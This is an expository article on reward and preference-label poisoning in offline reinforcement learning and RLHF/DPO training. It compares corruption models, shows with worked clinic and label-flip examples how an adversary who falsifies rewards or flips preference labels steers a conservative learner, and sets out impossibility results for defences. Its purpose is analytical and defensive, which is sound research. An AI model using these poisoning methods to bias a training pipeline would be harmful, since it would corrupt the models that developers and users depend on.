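# When conservatism protects against poisoned reward labels and when it does not

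## How a learner stays close to its data, and what a poisoned label is

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed set of past records. Each record holds a situation, the action that a person or an earlier program took in it, and a reward, which is a number scoring the result. The program cannot try actions itself to see what happens. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the usual reason for working under that limit, which is that accurate simulators of patients, students or customers are hard to build, and experiments on real people can do harm.

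Most methods in the field are conservative, meaning they penalise or forbid behaviour that the records do not support. They were designed to stop a program from acting on wild guesses about things nobody had tried. Reward poisoning is a different danger, the deliberate falsification of the rewards in the records or of the human preference judgements that play the same part in training language models. Conservatism protects against some kinds of poisoning but not others, and a small example shows roughly which.

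Suppose a clinic has 1,000 records of a mild infection. Doctors gave drug A to 500 patients and drug B to the other 500, and nobody received drug C. The reward is 1 if the patient recovered within a week and 0 otherwise. On drug A 350 patients recovered, and on drug B 300 did, so the average rewards are 0.70 and 0.60. Someone with an interest in drug B then gets into the database and changes 80 of drug A's recoveries to failures, which lowers its average to 0.54. A conservative learner will still avoid drug C, because there are no records of it. But drugs A and B both have plenty of records, so the learner chooses between them on reward alone and picks B.

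The edited table contains no sign of tampering. Drug B may really be better, or someone may have changed the figures for drug A, and the records would be the same either way. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) bases a proof on this ambiguity, because however a learner resolves it, it will choose the worse action in one of the two cases.

### Policies, support and coverage

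The formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expected sum when the learner starts by taking action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The clinic is the simplest case, with one state and one step, and is called a multi-armed bandit. If patients differ but each gets a single treatment, it becomes a contextual bandit. Answering one prompt with a language model is also a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action.

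The dataset is a list of tuples (s, a, r, s′), and μ(s, a) is the probability that a record concerns state s and action a. The support of the data is the set of pairs for which μ is above zero, so it includes drugs A and B but not drug C.

Support is a yes-or-no matter, while coverage comes in degrees. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of its time that a policy π would spend on the pair (s, a). The concentrability coefficient of that policy is the worst ratio between what the policy would visit and what the data contain:

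C(π) = the maximum, over all pairs (s, a), of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

The policy "always prescribe drug A" has a coefficient of 1/0.5 = 2, while "always prescribe drug C" has an infinite coefficient. When values are linear in a list of numerical features, theorists can use a less strict measure, the relative condition number, which compares the policy with the data along each direction of feature space and takes the largest ratio. Jiang and Xie point out that such a measure can stay finite even when the policy visits pairs missing from the data, provided the data cover the same feature directions.

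A guarantee may require the data to cover every policy under consideration or only one. All-policy concentrability is the largest coefficient over all those policies. Single-policy concentrability is the coefficient for the comparator policy, the one against which the guarantee measures the learner's loss (often, though not always, the best policy). Jiang and Xie give the example of a branching tree in which every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. With ten successive two-way choices, the all-policy coefficient is at least 1,024 whatever the data, while data from an expert cover the expert's own policy perfectly, with a coefficient of 1. Pessimism means ranking actions by a lower estimate of their value that falls as uncertainty grows, and with it a learner needs only single-policy coverage.

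Experimenters meet much the same range in D4RL, a public suite of offline datasets that *D4RL* (2020) introduced and that researchers still use to compare methods. Its best-known tasks are simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which have to run as fast as they can, in the last two cases without falling over. Each robot comes with five datasets, whose origins *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out:

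| Dataset | Where the records come from |
|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped at about a third of expert performance |
| medium-replay | the experience stored during the training of the medium policy |
| medium-expert | medium and expert records in equal parts |
| expert | a fully trained policy |

The random, medium and expert sets each hold a million steps. Scores follow a common scale, and *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula. A score is the learned policy's gain in return over the random policy, as a percentage of the expert's gain over the random policy. Zero therefore means no better than random, and 100 means as good as the expert. All five datasets for a robot share these two reference points, so a score of 60 means equally good running whether the policy learned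 from the random data or the expert data.

### Ways of staying close

A learner that simply maximises estimated value tends to fail offline. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to extrapolation error. The learner estimates values poorly for state-action pairs missing from the data, and by maximising it picks actions whose values it has greatly overestimated. An online learner would try those actions and correct its estimates, but an offline learner cannot, so it keeps the errors and bases further estimates on them.

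The most transparent remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. For the bandit case Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, score each action by its average recorded reward minus

b(a) = √( log(2K/δ) / (2N(a)) )

where K is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of records of action a, and δ is the probability of error that the analyst will tolerate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. In the clinic, with δ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.069 for each of drugs A and B, and drug C scores −1. The penalty earns its keep when counts are uneven. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a bandit in which the best action always pays 1/2 and each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. An inferior action that someone tried once, and that happened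 to pay, has a perfect average. They prove that choosing by raw averages can cost nearly 0.3 in expected reward even when the best action makes up about nine tenths of a dataset of 500 records or more.

Suppose the penalised score L(a) of every action a lies below the action's true mean reward by at most 2b(a), and let â be the action with the highest L, which the learner picks. For any comparator a, the true mean of â is at least L(â), which is at least L(a), which is at least the true mean of a minus 2b(a). So picking â instead of a loses at most 2b(a) in mean reward, however badly the data cover the other actions. In problems with many steps, the learner works backwards from the last step and subtracts a similar penalty at each one.

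Counting is hopeless when states are camera images or joint angles that never repeat exactly. Conservative Q-learning, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, does without counts and changes the training objective of the Q-function. The usual objective is to make Q(s, a) agree with the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. To this they add a term to be made small:

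α × (average Q over proposed actions − average Q over recorded actions)

The proposed actions are mostly ones the current Q-function gives high values, so training lowers values that are high without evidence and raises the values of actions in the data. The recorded rewards keep the values of seen actions roughly in place, or "anchored", in the word used by the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but no recorded rewards do this for unseen actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that when α is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy stays below its true value. In practice α is often between 1 and 10, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

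Another family leaves the values alone and holds the policy near the behaviour that produced the data. The plainest member is TD3+BC, in which Fujimoto and Gu took an existing online algorithm, TD3, and added a behaviour-cloning term. For each record (s, a) the policy π maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

so it gains by choosing actions with high estimated value and loses by straying from the action on record. The weight λ sets the balance. The change takes one line of code, plus a rescaling of the states, and on D4RL it matched much more elaborate methods of its time.

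Implicit Q-learning, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), goes further and never evaluates an unseen action. It estimates the value of a state from its recorded actions using expectile regression, a lopsided kind of averaging. At a setting of 0.9, errors for actions better than the current estimate weigh nine times as much as errors for actions worse than it. At 0.5 the result is the ordinary average, and as the setting approaches 1 the estimate approaches the value of the best action in the support. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. The algorithm is thus built to work like the clinic example, with the data determining the candidate actions and values computed from the reward labels ranking them.

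*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) also lists methods that prune rare actions outright and others that use adversarial training.

Language-model training uses another form of conservatism, which penalises the learner for departing from a reference policy π₀, typically a model that already writes fluent answers. The learner maximises expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the new policy π gives. For a single prompt x, the optimal policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). An answer with zero probability under π₀ therefore keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. Between two answers that π₀ can give, the difference in reward shifts the odds. In the example of drugs A and B, if the reference policy prescribes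 each half the time and β = 0.1, the true averages give odds of 2.7 to 1 for A, and the falsified ones give 1.8 to 1 for B. At β = 1 the odds stay close to even in both cases, because the heavier penalty weakens the effect of true and false labels alike.

### Preferences in place of rewards

Nobody can easily put a number on the quality of an essay, but most people can say which of two essays they like better. A preference label records that choice. To get from choices to rewards, researchers generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is

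σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

When two options have equal rewards, the label is equally likely to favor either one. The label favors the option with the higher reward with probability 0.73 when the gap is 1, and 0.95 when the gap is 3. Some labels will therefore normally disagree with the true ranking, so a single odd label is not evidence of tampering.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, the trainer fits a reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Then the trainer optimises a policy against that reward model, while the KL penalty β keeps the policy near the reference policy.

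Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The closed form above can be turned round to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only differences. So for a comparison in which the annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

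−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) )

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference policy. (Nika and colleagues add a small penalty on the distance between the two policies' parameters.) A label flip swaps y⁺ and y⁻, which reverses the direction of the update. Both answers were already in the dataset, so flipping the label adds nothing that a conservative learner would count as unsupported.

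### Chance, honest error and falsification

People often confuse three different reasons why labels mislead. The first is sampling error, where the labels are genuine but there are too few of them. For example, a good drug tried on four patients can look poor by chance, and collecting more records fixes this.

Honest misspecification is a fault in the rule for measuring reward. If a clinic cares about relapse within a year but records recovery within a week, every row has the wrong reward, and collecting more rows will not fix this. However, nobody designed the error to produce a particular result. Li and colleagues study extreme versions, in which they replace every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number or its own negative.

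A poisoned label is a false label that someone has put in the data deliberately. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an adversary inspects the clean records and then replaces a chosen fraction ε of them, called the contamination level. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who looks for the smallest number of added comparisons that will produce a particular target policy. Such attackers can place false labels exactly where they change the ranking, which random errors do only occasionally.

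Pessimism was designed for sampling error. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split a learner's loss into parts, one of which they call "spurious correlation": the learner picks an action because luck has inflated its estimate. They prove that a suitable penalty removes this part. Their proof assumes what they call compliance, which lets whoever collects the data choose actions in any way, even adversarially, but requires the rewards and next states to come from the real process. A falsified reward violates this assumption. Conservative Q-learning is also designed for sampling error, since the α that its lower bound requires shrinks as records accumulate and becomes negligible with unlimited data. That is sensible if chance is the only source of error. But if the clinic had ten times as many records, with the same 8% of them falsified, the penalty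 on each drug would fall from 0.069 to 0.022 while drug A's average would stay at 0.54.

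## Models of corruption: which labels change, how many and by how much

The falsifier in the clinic read the records first and chose which 80 to change. To prove a theorem about such attacks, researchers must specify whether the adversary sees the data beforehand, how many records they can change and by how much, and whether they can change anything besides the reward. Researchers make different assumptions, so a guarantee against "2% contamination" in one paper may not hold for "2% contamination" in another.

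This section compares corruption models using one dataset of 10,000 labels. Each label records a choice between a cautious answer A and a bold answer B, and annotators chose A in 7,300 of them. The adversary wants B to look better.

### Random flips and Huber's mixture

The mildest model is random label noise, in which every label has the same small probability of being reversed. Trainers sometimes add such noise on purpose. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, use randomised response, a privacy technique that flips each label with a probability the trainer chooses, so that no single label reveals its annotator's true preference. A 2% rate reverses about 200 of the 10,000 labels. About 146 of these go from A to B and 54 from B to A, so the flips partly cancel and A's count falls only from 7,300 to about 7,208.

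Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, gives the adversary more. Records come from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the honest distribution and Q is any distribution the adversary likes. It is as if a biased coin decided, record by record, whether the adversary gets to write it. The adversary may know P when choosing Q, but has no control over the coin. If Q always favours B, A's expected count falls to 7,154. As *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, ε fixes only the expected number of bad records. Here that number is 200, give or take about 14.

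In Huber's model, Q generates whole records, whereas *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea only to preference labels. Label i is drawn from (1 − α)Gᵢ + αBᵢ, where Gᵢ is the honest distribution for that comparison, Bᵢ is any other distribution, and α is at most 1/2. The adversary can push labels one way on medical prompts and another way on political ones, but each label is drawn from Bᵢ with probability only α.

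Limiting every label's chance of corruption gives more protection than limiting only the average chance. In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) study linear regression, which fits a numeric response to a list of features, when an adversary can corrupt only the responses. If every response has the same chance ε of corruption, the estimation error can shrink to zero as data accumulate, even for a fixed ε. (The estimator that achieves this needs an exhaustive search, and they give evidence that no fast algorithm can match it.) If ε is only the average chance, the adversary can concentrate the corruption on some points, and an error proportional to ε remains. Suppose 200 of our 10,000 labels concern drug doses. If each label has a 2% chance of corruption, about four of those 200 will be corrupted, but if 2% is only the average,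 the adversary can corrupt all 200 by leaving the other labels alone.

### An adversary who reads the data first

Under strong contamination, an adversary chooses which data to change. As Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define it in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the adversary inspects n honest samples, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. Zhang and colleagues extend this to offline RL, where the replacement can be any tuple (s, a, r, s′), with any real number as its reward. The version for preferences in Zhou, Wu and Orabona's analysis is narrower, since the adversary inspects the dataset and sets at most αn labels to 0 or 1, but leaves prompts and answers alone. With α at 2%, the adversary uses all 200 changes to switch labels from A to B, and A's count falls to 7,100.

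Capping preference flips at K is the same model, with a count instead of a fraction, so K = 200 here means α = 2%. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) also look for the fewest flips that bring the trained policy within a set distance of the attacker's target, rather than fixing K in advance. In their paper on defence, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), the defender has only the dataset after the attack and an upper bound on K, with no clean sample for comparison.

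For many statistical problems, seeing the data helps an adversary very little. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proves that it gives no essential extra power to an adversary who only adds points, and *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends the result to broad classes that include strong contamination. One exception is testing whether the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian is zero, which Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues study in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023). When the dimension is large enough to dominate everything else, an adversary who sees the sample forces the tester to collect about 1/ε times as many samples as an adversary who doesn't. At ε = 2% that is a factor of 50, ignoring constants and logarithms, though the gap disappears for testers that must run fast. The paper suggests secrecy about training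 data as a possible partial defence.

Secrecy looks less promising against reward poisoning. The worst case that Zhang and colleagues construct works for an adversary who knows how often each state and action occurs but has never seen the records. The equivalence results ignore constant factors, but a real attacker who can make 200 changes will care whether those changes take 146 or 200 votes from A.

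An attacker may know the learning algorithm but not the data, or the reverse. The blind adversary of Canonne and colleagues knows the algorithm but not the sample. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) assume an attacker who has the full dataset but does not know which algorithm will train on it.

None of these terms has a fixed meaning, so it is best to go by each paper's definition. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) makes the usual distinction, in which a strong adversary sees the sample and can modify points, while a Huber adversary can only add them. But Zhang and colleagues use Huber's name for the setting in which an adversary arbitrarily corrupts a fraction of the collected data, and Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative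 Reinforcement Learning*, refer to "a strong contamination model known as Huber contamination". The meaning of "adaptive" also varies. Canonne and colleagues use it to mean that the adversary has seen the whole sample, while Diakonikolas and colleagues mean only that a false response may depend on the features in its own record.

### Budgets that measure size

Counting changed records makes sense when every change is about equally large. Numeric rewards can move a little or a lot, so Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, add up the sizes instead. In a one-step problem each recorded reward is the true mean plus ordinary noise plus a corruption ζᵢ, and the budget is

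ζ = |ζ₁| + |ζ₂| + … + |ζₙ|

Corruption is harder to measure over many steps, because their adversary interferes during data collection, and one false next state alters everything that follows. They therefore measure how far the adversary shifts the sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state.

Ye and colleagues treat fixed-fraction contamination as a special case of a corruption budget ζ, with ε equal to ζ divided by the total number of steps, which works because they bound the rewards. But a budget of ζ does not guarantee that at most a fraction ε of the records is corrupted. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a budget of ζ = 200 on 10,000 records allows 200 changes of a full point, which is 2% contamination. It also allows a change of 0.02 to every record, which a guarantee for 2% contamination does not cover.

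Xu and colleagues cap any single change at B and the total change at C, because one extreme reward or many slightly odd ones would look suspicious and could expose the attack. In their main experiments, B is twice the largest reward in the dataset, and C is the total change needed to invert the sign of 30% of the rewards. If 10,000 rewards lie between −1 and 1 and have an average size of 0.5, C is 3,000, and an attacker who uses all of it must alter at least 1,500 records. This is much more than the attacker with 200 flips can do, since inverting 2% of the same rewards makes a total change of about 200.

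In the most extreme model, the adversary replaces the entire reward function. Xu and colleagues let the adversary choose any new function of state and action and relabel every record with its value. The states and actions do not change, so the result is identical to a dataset collected honestly in a different environment with the new reward function. Xu and colleagues apply their two caps to such replacements, while Li and colleagues set no cap in their experiments with zero, random and negated rewards.

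### Why one binary label can do only so much

The clinic's falsifier needs 51 changes to make drug B look better than drug A if each outcome must be 0 or 1, because the gap is 0.10 and each change moves an average over 500 patients by 1/500. If the reward field accepts any number, one change is enough. Replacing one recovery on drug A with −50 lowers that drug's average to 0.598, just below drug B's. Both attacks have a total size of 51, so a cap on the total can't rule out one without the other. A cap of 1 on each change rules out the second attack, and binary labels always satisfy that cap.

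Statisticians have known for decades that a single extreme value can badly distort an estimate, and estimators such as the median remove that danger. But Diakonikolas and Kane show that when a fraction ε of the data is corrupted, even an estimate of a Gaussian mean has an error proportional to ε that no amount of data removes.

For DPO the same limit appears in the gradient, which determines how a training step moves the policy. Yang and colleagues assume log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. An honest label contributes the gradient −β(1 − σ(z))v, and the flipped label contributes βσ(z)v, so a flip changes the gradient by βv, whatever the current policy. If no feature vector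 is longer than 1, one flip shifts the summed gradient by at most 2β. With β = 0.1, 200 flips among 10,000 labels therefore shift the average gradient by at most 0.004. In a neural network the shift also depends on the current parameters.

The protection is weaker when there are few similar comparisons. Flipping one label among hundreds has little effect, but flipping a prompt's only comparison reverses all the evidence for that prompt. The loss also matters. *Square χPO* notes that DPO's logarithmic loss can grow without bound on a label that contradicts a confident model, while a squared error between probabilities never exceeds 1.

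### Labels alone, or whole records

Nearly every change so far has left the list of actions and answers as it was. An adversary who can write whole records can also alter the apparent support of the data, which no label change can do. In the clinic, drug C had a penalised score of −1. If the adversary overwrites 18 of drug B's records with invented patients who took drug C and recovered, drug C's average becomes 1, its penalty 0.365 and its score 0.635, just above drug A's 0.631. With 1.8% of the records false, the conservative learner prescribes a drug that no patient ever took. An adversary can also narrow the support by deleting records. Removing the few records of a rare but good treatment keeps the learner from choosing it, without adding anything false.

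Theorems about "corrupted preferences" can cover different kinds of corruption. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) allows an adversary to corrupt an ε-fraction of comparisons, either by flipping the feedback or by manipulating the features of the behaviour being compared. The K-flip model allows only flips.

An attacker who injects new comparisons writes the prompts and answers as well as the labels, so injection belongs with the attacks on whole records. In a special case, Nika and colleagues let the attacker write the entire dataset. To make up 2% of the final data, an attacker must add 204 comparisons to the original 10,000. The original records all remain, so adding is weaker than replacing, though perhaps not by much. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) proves a related result for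 a tester deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample. Up to a constant factor, the tester needs no more samples against an adversary who can both add and remove at level ε than against one who only adds at level 2ε.

### What the learner has to know

Many defences need the size of the attack as an input, but an honest trainer rarely knows it. Vallinayagam and colleagues give pairs of distributions for which a test fails completely if it is tuned to a contamination level only slightly too low, with its two error probabilities summing to 1 in the limit. Tuning it slightly too high is safe but can greatly increase the number of samples required. Zhang and colleagues prove that in offline RL without full coverage, no learner can adapt in general to an unknown ε.

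| Model | What may change | Who chooses | On 10,000 labels | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Labels | Chance | About 200 flips at a 2% rate | The flip rate |
| Huber contamination | Whole records, or labels only | The adversary picks the false distribution; chance picks the records | About 200 at ε = 2% | An upper bound on ε |
| Strong contamination | Whole records, or labels only | The adversary, after reading the data | At most 200 at ε = 2% | An upper bound on ε |
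| At most K flips | Preference labels | The adversary, after reading the data | At most 200 at K = 200 | An upper bound on K |
| Cumulative budget ζ | Rewards and next states | The adversary, during collection | At ζ = 200, 200 rewards by 1 or all by 0.02 | ζ |
| Caps B and C | Rewards | The adversary, with the data but not the algorithm | At B = 1 and C = 200, at least 200 rewards if the attacker spends everything | Xu and colleagues specify no defence |
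| Injection | New prompts, answers and labels | The adversary | 204 additions for a 2% share | An upper bound on the share added |
| New reward function | Every reward | The adversary or an experimenter | All 10,000 | Which behaviour the data support |

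## Why ordinary pessimism can trust a false label

In the clinic, more records would shrink the pessimist's penalty but not the damage from false labels. The same holds more generally. Suppose a dataset has N records with rewards between 0 and 1, and a share p of them concern one action. An adversary who may change a share ε of all the records can spend every change on that action. It has pN records, and each false reward moves their sum by at most 1, so their average moves by up to

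εN / pN = ε/p

N cancels out. If ε is at least p, the adversary can set every reward label for the action. The factor 1/p is also the concentrability coefficient of the policy that always takes this action, so the better the data cover a policy, the less an adversary can distort its value.

The ordinary penalty, b(a) in Rashidinejad and colleagues, is proportional to 1/√N when p is fixed. The table compares it with the largest possible shift for two actions, when action 1 has 5% of the records and 2% of all labels may be false. The penalty allows a 1% chance of error for each action.

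| Records in all | Records of action 1 | Ordinary penalty on action 1 | Largest shift from false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.230 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.073 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.023 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.007 | 0.40 |

With 16 or fewer records of action 1, the penalty would exceed 0.40 and, by coincidence, also be large enough to offset the attack. More data shrinks the penalty, but the reward estimate may still be just as wrong.

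### Two explanations for the same records

Zhang and colleagues base their argument about unknown contamination on a bandit of this kind. In the row with 10,000 records and binary rewards, action 1 has 500 records with an average reward of 0.70, and action 2 has 9,500 with an average of 0.50. The data may be clean, in which case action 1 succeeds 70% of the time. Alternatively, action 1 may succeed only 30% of the time, and an adversary changed 200 of its 350 failures into successes. Action 2 has a true mean of 0.50 in both cases.

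An ordinary pessimist compares lower bounds:

- action 1: 0.70 − 0.073 = 0.627
- action 2: 0.50 − 0.017 = 0.483

The pessimistic learner picks action 1. This is the right choice if the data are clean, but it loses 0.20 per decision if they are poisoned. Of the adversary's 200 changes, 129 would have been enough to lift action 1's bound above action 2's.

Suppose the learner also subtracts the most that 200 false labels could have added, which is 0.40 for action 1 and 0.021 for action 2. The bounds become 0.227 and 0.462, so the learner picks action 2. This makes it safe against the attack, but if the data were clean, it loses 0.20 per decision, and more data of the same kind will never recover that loss. Some pessimistic algorithms add a corruption penalty on this principle, and their designers must make the same choice about its size. In this example, allowing for 76 false labels is enough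 to switch the decision.

A learner can also hedge by choosing at random. Jiang and Xie give an example of two actions with equal regret, where choosing between them at random halves the regret. Here a coin toss loses 0.10 on average under either explanation. No strategy has a better worst case, because the expected losses under the two explanations always add up to 0.20. A trainer who thinks the table probably wasn't poisoned should pick action 1, but that judgement has to come from outside the table, for instance from knowing who could edit it.

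### Which step of the proof fails

The guarantee for ordinary pessimism depends on two properties of the lower bounds, which Jiang and Xie distinguish. The bound must be valid for every action the learner might pick, meaning that it lies below the true mean. The comparator's bound must also be tight, meaning that it is not far below the true mean. Both properties hold when the data is unpoisoned and there are enough records.

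False successes destroy validity. In the poisoned case, action 1 has a true mean of 0.30 and a bound of 0.627.

False failures instead leave the lower bound valid but make it too loose. In the clinic example, drug A's falsified average put its lower bound at about 0.47, which is valid because the true average is 0.70. But the bound is 0.23 below the true average, and the ordinary analysis allows a gap of at most twice the penalty, or 0.14. An adversary can therefore mislead a pessimist without making any action look better than it is.

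### No learner can adapt to an unknown attack

Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the data lack full coverage, no learner can in general both do well on clean data and resist poisoning without being told which kind of data it has. If a learner's loss on clean data goes to zero as records accumulate, then for every ε up to 1/2 there is an environment in which an adversary who changes a share ε of the records makes that learner lose at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/4.

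The learner in this theorem may even know ε. What it does not know is whether the adversary acted at all.

The proof uses the fact that the two explanations can produce the same dataset. In our example, each record of action 1 gets a random number U between 0 and 1. If the true mean is 0.70, the record is a success when U is above 0.30, and if the true mean is 0.30, it is a success when U is above 0.70. The two datasets differ only where U falls between 0.30 and 0.70, which happens in about 200 of the 500 records. An adversary who changes those labels turns one dataset into the other. The number of labels to change varies by chance, and the probability of 1/4 in the theorem comes from the cases where the budget is large enough to change them all.

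The learner has the same records in both cases, so it must make the same choice in both. Doing well on clean data requires choosing action 1, which does badly when the data are poisoned.

The loss reaches 1/2 when action 1's share of the data equals ε, because the adversary can then rewrite all of its records. These records look the same whether they are clean and action 1's true mean is 1, or poisoned and its true mean is 0. If ε is 0.1% of 10,000 records, for example, action 1 has ten records, all of them false successes. The ordinary penalty of 0.515 gives it a lower bound of 0.485, just above action 2's 0.484. The learner therefore chooses action 1 and loses half the reward scale, even though the better action has 9,990 records and nearly perfect coverage.

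The worst loss depends on ε relative to the share of the rarest action that the learner is willing to choose, so a smaller ε alone does not reduce it. To rely on an action's apparent advantage, a learner that allows for corruption needs the action to have a large enough share of the data as well as enough records. With an allowance of 2% and unlimited data, action 1 would need about 9% of the records before its advantage of 0.20 could affect the learner's choice.

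With full coverage, however, a learner can limit its loss without knowing ε. If each action had 5,000 records, 200 false labels could shift the difference between the actions' averages by at most 0.04. A learner that picked the action with the higher average would lose at most about 0.04 under attack and almost nothing on clean data. In the linear setting described below, Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that uses robust regression and no pessimism penalty. The method doesn't need to know ε unless its regression routine does. But their bound is informative only when even the least-covered direction of the data has a weight above ε.

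### A loss that grows with the number of things to learn

Even full coverage leaves some loss. The other lower bound of Zhang and colleagues concerns problems with H steps in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. A table with S states and A actions fits this description if every state-action pair has its own feature, so that d = S × A. For any learner, and any way of spreading the records that someone fixes in advance, there is an environment where corruption of an ε-fraction forces a loss of order

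d × H × ε

with probability at least 1/4. The number of records does not appear in it, so unlimited data do not help. The adversary needs to change only rewards.

The proof starts from the pigeonhole principle, which implies that at least one of the d pairs has at most 1/d of the records. An adversary who concentrates on that pair can shift its average by dε. With 20 pairs and ε = 2%, the rarest pair has at most 5% of the data and the shift is 0.40, as it was for action 1.

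In a plain environment, a single state-action pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.20 and every other pair gives nothing. A richer environment is identical except that the rarest pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.40. If an adversary in the richer environment changes all the rarest pair's successes to failures, the data look as if they came from the plain one. A learner that chooses the 0.20 pair loses 0.20 per step in the richer environment, while one that chooses the rarest pair loses 0.20 per step in the plain one. Zhang and colleagues arrange the states in a branching tree, shallow enough that the learner can reach a rewarding action and repeat it for a good part of the H steps. The loss accumulates with each repetition, which produces the factor H.

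Spreading the records evenly across all d pairs is the best defence here, but it still gives each pair only 1/d of the records. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of the records can therefore overwrite every record of the rarest pair once d reaches 1/ε, which is 50 pairs at 2% contamination.

With full coverage, the robust regression method comes close to this limit. When coverage is as even as possible, its unavoidable error is of order H³dε, which matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H². *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which extends the theory to several learners, still cites this result for the claim that a nearly linear dependence on ε is optimal for a single agent.

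### Why estimating a mean is easier

This factor of d is absent when statisticians estimate the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian from contaminated data. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, give the best possible error as order √(d/n) + ε, where n is the number of samples. The first term reflects chance and vanishes as n grows, while the second, ε, does not depend on d. Fast algorithms reach the best possible error without knowing ε.

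How much harm false records can do depends on how much each record covers. Suppose a hospital takes 20 measurements from each of 10,000 patients, and an adversary falsifies 200 patients' records. Each of the 20 averages then includes 2% false data. Suppose instead that the hospital tries 20 drugs on 500 patients each. Each record now covers only one drug, so the adversary can falsify 200 records for the same drug, which is 40% of that drug's data. Zhang and colleagues call this a multi-task learning effect, because the learner has d separate averages to estimate (here, 20) and the adversary can choose which to attack.

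Pessimism also ranks actions by lower bounds, which are much harder to obtain than estimates when ε is unknown. Luo and Gao (2024) illustrate this in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* with the median of one-dimensional Gaussian data. Computing the median does not require knowing ε, and the median's error is of the best possible order, 1/√n + ε. But stating how large that error might be does require knowing ε, which the data do not determine.

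They prove that an interval valid for every contamination level up to 5% must have a length of at least order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

On clean data the second term vanishes, but the first remains. Halving the first term means raising the sample size to its fourth power, from 10,000 to 10¹⁶, because the interval must allow for possible contamination. A statistician who knew the data were clean could halve an ordinary interval by going from 10,000 to 40,000 samples. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues find a similar slowdown in higher dimensions, and give evidence that a broad class of fast algorithms cannot reach even this slow rate.

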